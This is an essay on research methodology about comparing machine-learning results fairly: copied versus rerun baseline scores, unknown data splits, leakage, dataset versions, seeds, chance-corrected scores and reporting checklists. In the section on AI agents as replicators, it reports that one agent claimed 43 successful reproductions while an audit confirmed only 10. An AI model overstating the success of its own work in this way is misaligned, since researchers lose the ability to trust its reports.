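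Other kinds of leakage, such as shared patients or tuning on the test set, still produce whole numbers of right and wrong answers, so a set of scores can pass every numerical check and still be misleading. Kolonin and Arinicheva got 0.44 without separate validation and test data. That score is possible, and no calculation from it would reveal how they chose the settings.

### Code, dataset versions and correspondence

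Released code is a better source than arithmetic if it includes the step that splits the data. Kolonin and Arinicheva published their code, but they found no reproducible code for either of the earlier papers. Babacan and colleagues uploaded their datasets and link to models trained on the synthetic and combined data, but not to the model trained on the original data, whose score appears in the main comparison. If that model were available, others could test it on new texts, and unusually high accuracy on some of the original texts could hint at which ones it was trained on.

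Code also needs the right version of the data, and published counts of this dataset vary:

- Shreevastava and Foltz describe 3,000 annotated texts, 39.2% of them undistorted.
- *Empowering Psychotherapy with Large Language Models* (2023) gives 2,531.
- Kolonin and Arinicheva give 2,530, of which 933 (36.9%) are undistorted.
- Sage and colleagues give 2,529.
- *Signs of Struggle* (2025) gives 2,526, with the same 933 undistorted texts.
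- Babacan and colleagues give 2,523, again with 933 undistorted.

Removing a few faulty rows hardly affects a score directly, but it can change the whole split. Kolonin and Arinicheva put every fifth text in the validation set. If another researcher deleted one row near the top of the file, every later text would move up one place, and the same rule would choose different texts. With a seeded random split, deleting a row would usually change the whole shuffle.

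Asking a paper's authors can settle questions about the split that calculation can't. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) obtained the annotated data directly from Shreevastava and Foltz. Kolonin and Arinicheva asked Babacan and colleagues about the licence for the combined dataset and got an answer, but they don't mention asking about the split. The most useful thing to request is a file with the identifier, correct label and prediction for each test text. It would confirm or correct the reconstructed counts and allow a paired comparison if the new model were run on the same texts.

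Some information may be impossible to recover. Authors who didn't save the split or the seed can't supply the list of test texts, and they may not remember how many settings they tried or how often they looked at the test score. The dataset also has no patient identifiers, so even a list of the 506 test texts wouldn't show whether any of their writers also wrote training texts.

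## Copying a baseline's score or running the baseline again

Kolonin and Arinicheva could have avoided most of the uncertainty about the baseline's split by training RoBERTa themselves and testing it on their own 506 texts. They would then have had to choose its settings, and poor choices would have made their own model look better. Researchers who rerun a baseline can test both models on the same examples, but they may tune the baseline badly or make mistakes in the code. If they copy its score instead, the score reflects tuning by the baseline's own authors, but the test examples are unknown.

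> gap with a copied score = real difference + effects of the different splits
> gap with a rerun baseline = real difference + points the baseline loses through poor tuning or errors

Chance in training affects the new model's gap to both the copied score and the rerun score. Different splits can favour either model. Rerunning the baseline usually favours the new model, because researchers tend to know their own method better and spend more time on it. Gundersen and colleagues cite a review by Belz and colleagues (2021), which found that replications under the same conditions gave worse results than the original more often than better ones.

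### Baselines that were too weak

Researchers in several fields have found that they were comparing new methods with weak baselines. In language modelling, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) found that the LSTM, a neural network design from the 1990s, outperformed more recent models once they regularised it properly to keep it from memorising its training data. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) found the same problem in recommender systems. When they carefully set up plain matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers, on a standard set of film ratings, it beat the scores previously reported for it and for every newer method.

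Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) re-examined metric learning, in which a model learns to place similar images close together. They found that improvements over decade-old methods were marginal at best, although papers had claimed to more than double those methods' accuracy. Hidasi and Czapp (2023) compared six third-party versions of GRU4Rec, a popular recommender, with the official one and found missing features or errors in the third-party code. Anyone who used such a version as a baseline would have been testing a different and often weaker method.

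The problem persists in recent work. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, 2026) examined recent methods that apply large language models to graphs whose nodes carry text. In Cora, a common example, each node is a research paper, each link is a citation, and the task is to predict each paper's topic. One 2025 study reported that a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard model that combines each node's data with its neighbours', predicted the correct topic for 48.42% of Cora's test papers. The original GCN paper had reported 81.5% in 2017 with the same number of labelled examples.

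The two experiments gave the network different descriptions of each text, and Podstawski has not established that everything else was the same. The choice of score still matters, because a new model with 70% accuracy would be more than 21 points ahead of the first GCN score and more than 11 points behind the second.

Podstawski also found a mistake in another study's released code for loading Cora. The code took the texts from one file and the topics from another that listed the papers in a different order, so only 18.4% of the texts were paired with the right topic. Podstawski trained a simple word-count classifier on data loaded this way, and it was right 29.1% of the time, slightly less than if it had always guessed the most common topic. With texts and topics correctly matched, it was right 80.9% of the time. The study had reported 28.7% to 29.7% accuracy for models that used only the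 text, and concluded that the links alone were enough to predict Cora's topics. Podstawski can't tell whether this code produced the published figures, but the mistake would produce figures like these.

### Copied scores that disagree on the same split

Copying a baseline's score can be risky even when the split is standard. KCoT, a 2026 method, used a split published with LLaGA, an earlier method. Podstawski checked part of KCoT's results and found that all 32 baseline scores there were identical to those in the LLaGA paper. The KCoT paper states that it adopted LLaGA's settings, but Podstawski found no statement that it had copied the scores.

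Another 2026 paper, on a method called RGLM, reported very different scores for the same methods on the same split of PubMed, a larger citation dataset:

| Method | Earlier figure | Figure in the RGLM paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 95.03% (LLaGA paper) | 90.34% | 4.7 points |
| GraphGPT | 94.23% (KCoT paper) | 81.76% | 12.5 points |

A new method with 92% accuracy would beat both baselines' scores in the RGLM paper but neither of their earlier scores. The papers don't show that the two sets of scores came from matching configurations. RGLM's released script turns each text into numbers with a particular language model, which may not be the one used for the earlier scores. To copy a score safely, a researcher therefore needs to know the baseline's inputs and settings as well as its test examples.

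A baseline's published score may also come from settings tuned on the test set. The released code for LLM4HeG, a 2025 method, tries a range of settings and keeps the one with the highest average test accuracy over ten seeds. Podstawski repeated this selection with three simpler models on five datasets. Compared with choosing on validation data, it raised accuracy by 0.30 points on average and 0.91 at most. This bias is small compared with the differences in the table, though the full LLM4HeG system could have gained more or less than the simpler models.

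### Cheap baselines on three papers' own splits

In the main experiment, Podstawski copied the published scores of the language-model methods from three studies and ran low-compute baselines on the same splits. This avoids rerunning the language models, and any undertuning would affect only the low-compute baselines. It is possible only if the splits can be recovered.

Podstawski could download the exact sets for LLM4HeG and KCoT, but had to recreate most of the splits for the third study, LLMNodeBed, from its released code and seeds. Podstawski rewrote the splitting function and used the same seeds, but did not check whether the original program had drawn other random numbers before splitting the data. If it had, the same seed would give a different split, so these splits are probably but not certainly identical to the originals. Podstawski couldn't recover the split for the version of WikiCS,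 a set of linked Wikipedia articles, with few labels, because the published file had 20 columns of assignments, which the released code couldn't use. Podstawski left that version out, leaving 24 tasks.

Each of the four baselines got 50 trials to find good settings, and Podstawski chose among them using only validation scores. Podstawski then compared the results with the best language-model method that each study reported for the task. This is a demanding standard because the best of several test scores tends to be too high by chance, an effect known as the winner's curse.

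The simplest baseline feeds word counts to logistic regression. A second version adds the word counts of linked nodes. Correct & Smooth starts with the simple word-count predictions, uses the errors on training nodes to correct nearby predictions, and then makes the predictions of linked nodes more alike. The last baseline ignores the links and trains a small neural network on text representations from e5, a ready-made language model. In the table, a gap is the published score minus the simple baseline's score.

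| Baseline | Median gap, in points | Within 3 points or better, of 24 tasks | Significantly worse, of 22 | Significantly better, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 5.5 | 3 | 17 | 1 |
| Word counts with linked nodes | 3.0 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Correct & Smooth | 2.3 | 15 | 12 | 1 |
| e5 with a small network | 2.8 | 12 | 10 | 1 |

The published methods kept a significant lead over Correct & Smooth on 12 of the 22 tasks that allowed a test, and they were significantly ahead of all four baselines on eight. Those eight included six of LLMNodeBed's eight tasks with few labelled examples but only one of its nine tasks with many. The typical lead over Correct & Smooth was also smaller when labels were plentiful, at 1.6 points compared with 2.5 when they were few. This fits LLMNodeBed's conclusion that language models help most when labels are scarce.

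On Reddit posts, the best published methods scored more than ten points higher than Correct & Smooth. But on a set of Amazon products, Correct & Smooth scored 55.9%, higher than the best version of LLM4HeG at 52.3%.

KCoT reports neither the number of runs nor their spread, so nobody can test its two leads of 1.4 and 4.7 points over Correct & Smooth for significance. On the 12 tasks with a fixed split, the significance tests covered variation between training runs but not sampling error, so some of the significant leads might not hold on other test examples. A lead that wasn't significant might still be real, especially since each of LLMNodeBed's results comes from only four runs.

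After seeing interim results, Podstawski also adopted the rule of naming one version of each baseline in advance. Podstawski discloses this change, and the rule makes the low-compute baselines look worse than picking the best version for each dataset would. But the analysis still wasn't fully planned beforehand.

### How often a rerun works

A replication study by Gundersen and colleagues gives some idea of how often researchers who try to rerun a baseline will get it to work. The team chose the ten most-cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, set aside eight that needed new data or special hardware, and tried to replicate the other 22.

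| What the original authors shared | Papers | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 86% |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 33% |

The difference is large, but the sample is small. If sharing code made no difference, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. "Partly reproduced" can also mean very little, because a paper needed only one matching experiment to qualify. One paper in that group had 68 experiments. The team completed 12% of them and matched about one experiment.

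Gundersen and colleagues conclude that documenting data matters more than documenting code. Besides the earlier failures with unreported splits and mismatched dataset versions, they could not reproduce the one paper that used an unspecified part of a dataset. But they reproduced all four papers whose code gave no random seeds, and four of the five that shared code for the method but not for the experiments.

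This contrast is partly a result of the sample, because most of the code problems on the team's list can arise only when authors share code, and the team reproduced six of the seven papers whose authors did. The result shows only that poorly documented code was usually better than none, not that poor documentation is harmless. The finding about data is more directly useful here, because a missing split is a reason to rerun a baseline but also makes it harder to tell whether the rerun was correct.

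Even released code may not be what produced the published score. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent to compare 100 papers with their code. Authors had released code for 87 of the papers, but only eight papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. Missing code and mismatches between the paper and the code were the most common problems. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the agent's findings and judged 1.7% of them wrong.

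### AI agents as replicators

AI agents could make reruns easy enough to become routine. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the team decided in advance which result to test and how close the agents had to come for it to count as reproduced. The result usually came from the least demanding experiment that supported the main claim. The agents received the paper, whatever its authors had released, and limited computing time.

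| What the original authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

Rerunning a baseline on a new split usually means training the model again, so the middle row is the closest comparison. Each agent tried each paper only once, so the rates are rough, and the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance.

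The average run cost $12.21, mostly for computing time. The four agents together succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts, so each success cost about $66. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing allowance, so lack of computing power was rarely the obstacle. In 63 attempts, the agent wrote the method itself without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method checked the rebuilt parts first. In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human replications to compare these with, so they can't tell how many misses came from the agent's mistakes and how many from seeds or hardware.

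An agent's own verdict is not a reliable reason to accept a baseline it reran. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but a separate language model that audited the logs and outputs confirmed only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most successful agent, claimed 19 successes, but the audit found 27. The auditor was also imperfect, and its verdicts on successful reproductions had an F1 of 0.82 when Salunkhe and colleagues compared them with human ones.

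These success rates probably understate what current agents can do, because the team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. The team also notes that recent models have effectively solved CORE-Bench, an earlier test that includes only papers whose released code is known to work. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tested agents, including one based on GPT-5.4, on social-science papers without their code. More than 40% of the coefficients that the strongest agents produced matched the published ones exactly after rounding. However, few of those analyses involve training a large model, so the task is different.

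Similar difficulties arose in a larger effort, a 2026 challenge in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from the ICML conference (Abid, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*). The participants verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some claims that a paper was wrong were themselves mistaken. One agent's failure to reach a baseline's published score is therefore weak evidence against that score.

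The company SAI tried to reproduce the 168 papers chosen for talks at the same conference. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026), it completed 105 reproductions and confirmed more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the same two counts, but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The eight papers are 8% or 9% of the total, depending on which report is right.

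SAI estimated that rerunning every experiment in a paper would cost a median of about $8,900, and more than $100,000 for 17 of the papers. The cost in *RECLAIM* was far lower, at $12 per run, because Salunkhe and colleagues chose one small experiment per paper and excluded expensive ones. A researcher who needs one baseline on one dataset will usually pay closer to the lower figure. Four of the papers relied on models that their providers had since withdrawn, so a copied score is the only one available for such baselines.

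### Using both scores

Researchers can learn more by both copying a baseline's score and rerunning the baseline than by doing either alone. A sound procedure starts by reproducing the published number, with the original code and split if they are available. Podstawski ran this kind of check for two standard graph models on three datasets with a public split, and every score came within 0.6 points of the published one. An error like the mismatched Cora files would be obvious at this stage if it affected the datasets being checked.

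If the original split is unavailable, the check is much less precise. In the example with 506 texts, a correct rerun on different texts could differ from the published score by 6 points through chance alone. Averaging the rerun over many splits helps, but the published score still has a margin of error of 4.2 points. The check can therefore reveal a broken program, but not a baseline that is two points too low.

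The next step is to train and test both methods on the same several splits. Researchers should not reuse the baseline's released weights. If the released model was trained on a random 80% of the data, about 80% of the examples in any new random test set would have been in its training data.

Both methods should also get the same tuning budget and choose their settings only on validation data. Fifty trials each is a clear rule, but it may not be entirely fair. Fifty trials can cover two settings much better than ten, and the new model's developers have usually tried many designs before the official search begins. If the baseline's best validation score is still rising near the end of its trials, it probably needs more trials.

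Researchers can also report the copied and rerun scores side by side in a table, with the source of each score. In this table, a model wins a comparison if its lead is larger than the margin of error for that comparison.

| New model against copied score | New model against rerun baseline | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | Wins | The best evidence for a real improvement |
| Does not win | Wins | The rerun is too weak, or the copied score is too high |
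| Wins | Does not win | The copied score is too low, or the new model had an easier test set |
| Does not win | Does not win | No support for an outperformance claim |

A new model can beat both the copied score and the rerun baseline without being better. This can happen if the new split has leakage that helps the new model more than the baseline. It can also happen if the authors gave the new model more training data than the copied baseline had and also tuned the rerun badly.

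When the new model beats the rerun baseline but not the published score, the likely explanation depends on whether the researchers first reproduced that score with the original code and split. If they did, the program works, and the baseline's lower score on the new split points to a harder test, less training data, leakage in the old split or poor retuning. For example, DGL's score on CREMA-D fell ten points after Rheude and colleagues corrected the split and the choice of checkpoints. If the researchers never reproduced the published score, they should suspect their own rerun first.

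When the new model beats the copied score but not the rerun, the rerun deserves more weight, because it used the same examples as the new model and any undertuning would have lowered its score. Rendle and colleagues found on a large scale that published scores for matrix factorisation were too low. A new model that doesn't beat the rerun may still be slightly better than the baseline, since comparisons on small test sets often miss real differences.

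Copying a baseline's score without rerunning it is reasonable when the test examples, metric, inputs and training data all match, and the new model's lead is well outside the margin of error. It may also be unavoidable when a model is closed or very expensive to train. Otherwise, a baseline that takes little compute is worth running on the new split, even if the main competitor's score has to be copied. Kolonin and Arinicheva tested Qwen 2.5 as such a baseline, and their lead over it was much smaller than over the recalculated RoBERTa score.

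### Scores corrected for chance

In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts propose another way to compare studies. They convert each score to a scale on which 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, using the formula for Cohen's kappa. They treat the result as an effect size, a measure that medical researchers and psychologists use to compare results from different studies.

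The calculation starts with the weighted F1 that a random guesser would get. Suppose a share a of the test texts belongs to class A, and the guesser picks A with the same probability. A share a of its guesses of A will be right, so its precision is a. It will find a share a of the texts in class A, so its recall is also a, and therefore so is its F1. Weighting each class by its size gives

> chance F1 = a² + b² + c² + ...
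> kappa = (model's F1 − chance F1) / (1 − chance F1)

The paper's general kappa formula has the wrong term in the denominator, but its F1 formula is correct. A reader who knows the dataset's class proportions can estimate the chance level for a random split even if the paper doesn't report the split.

Correcting for chance can change which score looks better. In one of their experiments, models that could assign several distortions to a text had a weighted F1 of 0.609 on one set of labels and 0.575 on another. The corresponding kappas were 0.283 and 0.348. These scores imply a chance F1 of about 0.45 for the first set and 0.35 for the second, so 0.575 was the larger improvement over guessing.

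However, kappa does not fully remove the effect of class balance. The classifier from the earlier example, which flags 60% of positives and 5% of negatives, gives these results:

| Share of positives | Weighted F1 | Chance F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.929 | 0.870 | 0.46 |
| 12% | 0.907 | 0.789 | 0.56 |

The classifier's error rates are the same in both rows, but its kappa rises by 0.10. The formula fixes only the two ends of the kappa scale, so a score between them can still change when the class proportions change.

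Kappa can't correct for training size, leakage or test difficulty, because chance F1 depends only on the class shares in the test set. Two test sets with the same shares have the same chance F1 even if one is much harder or contains copies of training examples. Kappa also slightly enlarges any distortion in the model's F1. With a chance F1 of 0.17, leakage that adds 0.05 to F1 adds 0.06 to kappa.

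Comparing kappas from different studies could mislead, as the cognitive-distortion data show. The reconstructed counts for the RoBERTa baseline give a weighted F1 of 0.574 over all 11 classes. If the magnification and mental-filter texts are equally common, chance F1 is 0.174 and kappa is 0.400/0.826 = 0.48. Sharma and colleagues trained a similar model, MentalRoBERTa, on the human labels for the same 11-way task and got kappas of 0.24 to 0.26. By this measure, the baseline is nearly twice as far above chance. But the baseline probably trained on 80% of the texts and MentalRoBERTa on about 70%, the test sets differ, and the baseline's near-perfect separation of distorted from undistorted texts suggests leakage. Kappa doesn't correct for any of these differences.

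## Reporting that lets a reader check a comparison

Babacan and colleagues could have answered most of the questions about their baseline by publishing a small file with a row for each of the roughly 2,530 texts. Each row would give an identifier, the text's set, the correct label and, for test texts, the model's prediction. A reader could then count the classes, recalculate the macro F1 and search for texts that appear in two sets. Kolonin and Arinicheva could have tested their own model on the same 506 test texts.

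The table lists what authors should publish in such a file and in the notes that go with it.

| What to publish | False gap that it removes or exposes |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the examples in each set | Test sets of different difficulty, training sets of different sizes |
| Dataset version and checksum | Rows that someone added, deleted or relabelled between the two papers |
| Splitting rule and grouping variable, such as the patient | Leakage through related examples |
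| Class counts in each set | Differences in F1 or accuracy that come from class balance |
| What the validation data decided, and how many settings the authors tried | Tuning on the test set |
| The prediction for each test example | Chance in the test set, different versions of a metric |
| Number of splits and seeds | A lucky split or training run |
| Origin of every baseline score | A badly tuned rerun, or a score copied from different conditions |

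A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character in the file changes the code, so two researchers can check whether they have the same data by comparing codes, without sending each other the data.

Per-example predictions let a reader make a paired comparison without rerunning the baseline. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compares two versions of Ru-Jev, a Russian-language model that picks one of several answers supplied by the user, and releases both versions' predictions. Each version is right on 8,120 of 10,157 shared questions. On 1,680 questions only one version is right, 840 for each version. These counts give a 95% margin of error of 0.8 percentage points for the difference in accuracy. A reader who had only the two accuracies would have to treat the test sets as separate, which gives a margin of 1.1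 points.

Class counts can expose errors in the data as well as differences in class balance. One of Ru-Jev's tasks is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable Russian. The dataset's publishers keep the labels of its test sentences secret, but a fault in Ru-Jev's code marked 2,788 of them "unacceptable" and mixed them into the training and validation data. On the validation set with these sentences included, the newer version had an accuracy of 64.7%, while always answering "acceptable" would have scored 59.9%. Without the mislabelled sentences, the model scored 68.9%, which is lower than the 73.7% for always answering "acceptable". A published class count would have shown about 60% of sentences labelled acceptable, compared with 74% under the real labels.

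### Why a seed alone is not enough

A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and each random step in a program uses the next numbers in that sequence. Suppose the clinic's program draws one number for each message and puts the message in the test set if the number is below 0.2. The seed produces 0.71, 0.13, 0.55, 0.92, 0.08 and 0.34, so of the first five messages, the second and fifth go into the test set. A colleague then adds an earlier step that uses one random number. The five messages now get 0.13, 0.55, 0.92, 0.08 and 0.34, so the first and fourth go into the test set. The seed and the splitting rule are the same, but the two test sets have no messages in common.

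This happened to Ru-Jev. The program that prepared its thirteen tasks drew all its random numbers from one shared stream. Between versions 1.1 and 1.3, Beskorovainyi added new wordings for the answer options, which used up more random numbers and changed the validation sets of several tasks prepared later. In the acceptability task, 90.3% of the new validation sentences had been in the old version's training data. A fresh random draw would produce about that much overlap, because the program used 90% of the sentences for training.

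On the new validation set, version 1.1 scored 90.9% and version 1.3 scored 64.7%, an apparent loss of 26 points. But version 1.1 scored only 65.0% on sentences outside its training data, so nearly the whole gap came from the redrawn split. All three figures are approximate because they include some mislabelled sentences. Comparing the lists of examples revealed the cause of the gap, which publishing the seed would not have done.

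Beskorovainyi now seeds each task's split from the task's name, so changes to one task don't affect the others' splits. To check the fix, Beskorovainyi rebuilt the previous release's data and confirmed that six tasks whose answer options had never changed kept the same validation rows. Adding or deleting rows within a task can still change its split.

A rule based on identifiers also avoids that problem. The clinic could run each patient's identifier through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same large number, and put the patient's messages in the test set if that number is divisible by five. About a fifth of patients would be in the test set, each patient's messages would stay together, and deleting one message would not move any others. The authors should still publish the list, in case a later version of the dataset changes the identifiers.

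The list and the checksum must cover everything the model reads, so an identifier should stand for the answer options as well as the question. In another mistake, Beskorovainyi matched questions by their text alone, which produced an apparent gain on detecting toxic comments, from 72.2% to 95.4%. The old version of the model had seen only one wording of the answer options in training, and it scored 96.1% with that wording.

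Later, Beskorovainyi checked the data for a new training run against a local copy. The checksum and row counts matched, but matching checksums show only that two files are identical. The local copy was out of date, so the new run trained on the wrong data. Counting the distinct answer options for one task revealed the error, because the old file had 120 and the correct one had 198.

### What the existing instruments require

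NeurIPS requires a completed checklist with every 2026 submission and rejects papers that leave it out. Authors must state whether the paper gives the training and test details needed to understand the results, such as data splits. If they report error bars, they should state which source of variation the bars cover, such as the split or the model's starting values. They should also give the version of each dataset, provide scripts that reproduce the baselines, and say whether the project used more computing power than the reported experiments, which could hint at unreported tuning. However, authors can answer "No" with a reason, and that is generally not grounds for rejection.

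*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist agreed by 19 researchers from several disciplines. It is meant for studies that use machine learning to answer a scientific question, not for papers that propose new methods. It is more specific about splits than the NeurIPS checklist. Authors who follow it describe the split or cross-validation folds, the outcome frequencies, how they chose and tuned the model, and how they handled duplicates and related examples. They also justify their choice of baselines.

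Model info sheets, the forms that Kapoor and Narayanan proposed for ruling out each type of leakage, are narrower. Princeton University's page on them acknowledges that the sheets are voluntary and can't stop authors from making false claims, and that outsiders can verify a sheet only if they can rerun the analysis.

TRIPOD+AI (2024) updates an older guideline on reporting prediction models in medicine. In 2024, the industry group MLCommons introduced Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets.

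| Instrument | What it covers on splits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 checklist | Splits as part of the training and test details, source of variation in error bars | Which examples are in each set |
| REFORMS | Split or folds, outcome frequencies, model selection, duplicates and related examples | Which examples are in each set |
| Model info sheets | Reasons why each type of leakage is absent | Chance, training size and class balance |
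| TRIPOD+AI | How researchers divided the data, numbers of participants and outcomes in each analysis | Which participants are in each set |
| Croissant | Dataset version, file checksums and, if the publisher adds it, the split of each example | How researchers used the sets |

None of these explicitly requires authors to state whether they copied each baseline score or reran the baseline. Only Croissant can record the full list of examples, but it describes a dataset, not an experiment, so authors who draw their own split would have to publish a new Croissant file for it.

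The *Reproducibility Checklist* from NAACL 2021, a language-technology conference, includes split details, label distributions and the validation score for each reported test score. The last item deserves wider use. Choosing a model by its validation score inflates that score, so if the test score is well above it on similar data, a reader has reason to ask how the model was chosen.

### Do checklists change what authors do?

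The most encouraging figure is for sharing code and data, not splits. According to Kapoor and colleagues, about half of the papers at NeurIPS 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce their results. Joelle Pineau and colleagues introduced a checklist the next year, and the share rose above 75% even though sharing was optional. But NeurIPS also introduced a code submission policy in 2019, so the checklist may explain only part of the increase.

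The evidence that checklists improve the reporting of splits is weaker. In the audit by Coakley and colleagues, documentation of splits improved faster after a checklist at only one of the five conferences, NeurIPS. This may be because reviewers can quickly see whether a paper links to code, but need more thought to judge a description of a split. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, for example by randomly assigning authors different checklists.

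Authors who promise to share material later often don't. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had offered to share data on request. For 1,669 of those papers (93%), the authors did not share it. In a separate study of 204 papers in the journal *Science*, only 44% of authors responded to a request for their materials. Authors should therefore publish the list of examples with the paper. For its 2026 track on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS required authors to submit final data and code on the same day as the paper.

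Checking a paper's code and data takes much more work than collecting them. Two editors of a special issue on predicting children's life outcomes spent 13 months trying to reproduce its 12 papers from the papers' code and data, and succeeded with seven. A file of identifiers and predictions takes far less work to check, because a reader can recalculate the scores without installing or training anything.

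### Exposure statements and overlap checks

For a pretrained model, the hardest item to supply is a list of training examples, since the model may have learned from several earlier collections. *CFM-Bench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial substitute. It tests models on radio channels, which are records of how a wireless signal changes between transmitter and receiver. Records made a millisecond apart are nearly identical, so the benchmark uses grouped splits, which keep all the records from a drone flight, walk or measuring session in the same split.

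Every result on the benchmark should come with a data-exposure statement, in which developers summarise the data they used and list any places, measurement campaigns, simulated scenes or journeys it shares with the benchmark. If they had access to data from a test flight or session, even unpublished records, their result goes into a separate "test-exposed" group. A developer might write in the statement, "pretrained on other flights from the same campaign, but not on the test flight". A reader would then know that the training data probably included the site but not the route.

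Gao and colleagues also give the number of independent units in each set. The drone test set has 2,048 records, but they all come from one flight. A reader who applied the usual formula to 2,048 examples would get a margin of error that is far too small. The team's plots of class shares in each set also show that eight of the answers in this test set never occur in the training set.

The team doesn't fully follow its own rule, since its results section describes how it adapted several pretrained models to the benchmark but not which data those models had been pretrained on. An exposure statement also depends on developers knowing what was in their data and reporting it honestly.

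Developers who do have the training data can measure the overlap and rescore the model without the overlapping items. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether a translation of a word problem into formal logic is equivalent to a reference translation. Their test set has 950 translations of 197 problems and shares no identifiers with the training data. But when they standardised the problems' text and compared it, they found that 298 of the 950 translations came from problems that were also in the training data under other identifiers.

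The paper reports that the model's AUC was 0.961 on all 950 rows and 0.955 on the 652 without matching text. The strongest competing approach, a vote among five answers, had an AUC of 0.863 on all the rows. The paper's main comparison doesn't give that approach's score on the 652, but the overlap appears to add only 0.006 to the model's AUC, so it is unlikely to explain a lead of almost 0.1. The paper also describes its training and test problems as "strictly disjoint", which is true only of their identifiers. The 298 rows with matching text are a minimum count of the overlap, because text matching would miss reworded problems.

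Organisers who keep the test set hidden, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues do for NitiBench+, can prevent developers from training on it directly. But the NitiBench+ questions come from real Thai court decisions, and the team copied the reference answers from those decisions, which may be in a model's training data. Readers can't search a hidden set for duplicates, and they can't run a paired comparison unless the organisers release the results for each question.

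### Costs and objections

Privacy is the most serious obstacle for medical data. Authors shouldn't publish patients' hospital numbers, and hashing them may not be enough. If the numbers have seven digits, anyone could hash all ten million possibilities and look for matches. A random code for each patient is safer if the hospital keeps the key. Labels and predictions can also be sensitive, so authors may have to store the file with the restricted data, where only approved researchers can open it.

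Restricted data also make authors' statements harder to check. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, a brain imaging study, notes that model info sheets have this problem. It suggests keeping part of the data in a "lockbox" until the final evaluation, or testing on a different dataset. Authors can also release synthetic data, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest. Outsiders could use it to look for mistakes in the code, but not to confirm the published score.

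Licences are usually a smaller problem, because a list of identifiers contains none of the original material. Anyone who combines datasets into a benchmark still has to keep track of their licences. CFM-Bench combines six sources under four data licences, two of which forbid commercial use, and the team can redistribute one of the sources only where its original terms permit.

Publishing test questions and answers makes it easier to train language models on them. If the dataset is already public, a list of identifiers adds little to this risk. For a new dataset, authors can publish the full training and validation sets but withhold the test answers. Gao and colleagues published their test sets so that others could reproduce the results, but accept that this can't prevent undeclared reuse. They suggest adding hidden journeys or sessions to a later leaderboard.

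A fixed list also encourages researchers to tune their methods to one split. Authors can reduce this risk by publishing several numbered lists and naming one as the main split. In 1994, Prechelt similarly provided each Proben1 dataset in three orders. Later researchers can run models that need little compute on every list and those that need a lot on the main list only.

Some researchers think that conferences already have too many rules. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, complains of "statistics creep" at NeurIPS. In 2023, the conference's question on error bars gave only the random seed as an example, and in 2024 the organisers added detailed guidance on sources of variation, including the split. Whatever the merits of those rules, most of the items in the list above are files and facts, not statistics. Readers who want a different error bar can calculate it from the per-example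 predictions.

### Wording for tables and claims

Better reporting in a new paper doesn't recover an old baseline's split. When that split stays unknown, researchers should describe only the comparison they made. They can say that one score is higher than the other, but the scores may not support a claim that one model is better.

| What the authors have | Wording they can defend |
|---|---|
| A copied score with unknown test examples | "Higher than the published score, split unknown" |
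| A copied score, a known test-set size and a gap outside the margin of error | "Higher than the published score by more than sampling error would explain; training data and test difficulty may differ" |
| A copied score on the same standard split | "Higher than the published score on the same test examples" |
| A rerun baseline with equal tuning, but a gap within the paired margin | "Higher than our rerun on the same examples, but within the margin of error" |
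| A rerun baseline with equal tuning and a gap outside the paired margin | "Better on the same examples" |

A claim that the method itself is better, not just better on one split, needs results from several splits and preferably from several datasets.

In the example with 506 texts, if the baseline's split is unknown, researchers could write: "Our model's accuracy is 65% on 506 texts. The baseline's published accuracy is 61%, on test texts we could not identify. If the baseline's test set was a separate random sample of the same size, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about 6 points."

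If the researchers had the baseline's predictions for the same 506 texts, and one model was right and the other wrong on 10% of them, they could write: "Our model is 4 points better on the same examples (95% interval 1.3 to 6.7)."

A results table should show the same distinctions. Here is an invented one:

| Model | Accuracy | Origin of score | Test texts | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
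| Baseline | 61% | Copied from its paper | Unknown | Unknown |
| Baseline, rerun | 62% | This paper, 50 settings tried | 506, list released | 1,619 |
| New model | 65% | This paper, 50 settings tried | The same 506 | 1,619 |

Authors often bold the highest score in a column. In a table like this one, they should compare only rows scored on the same test texts when choosing which score to bold. Bolding the highest of all three scores would imply a ranking that the copied score can't support.

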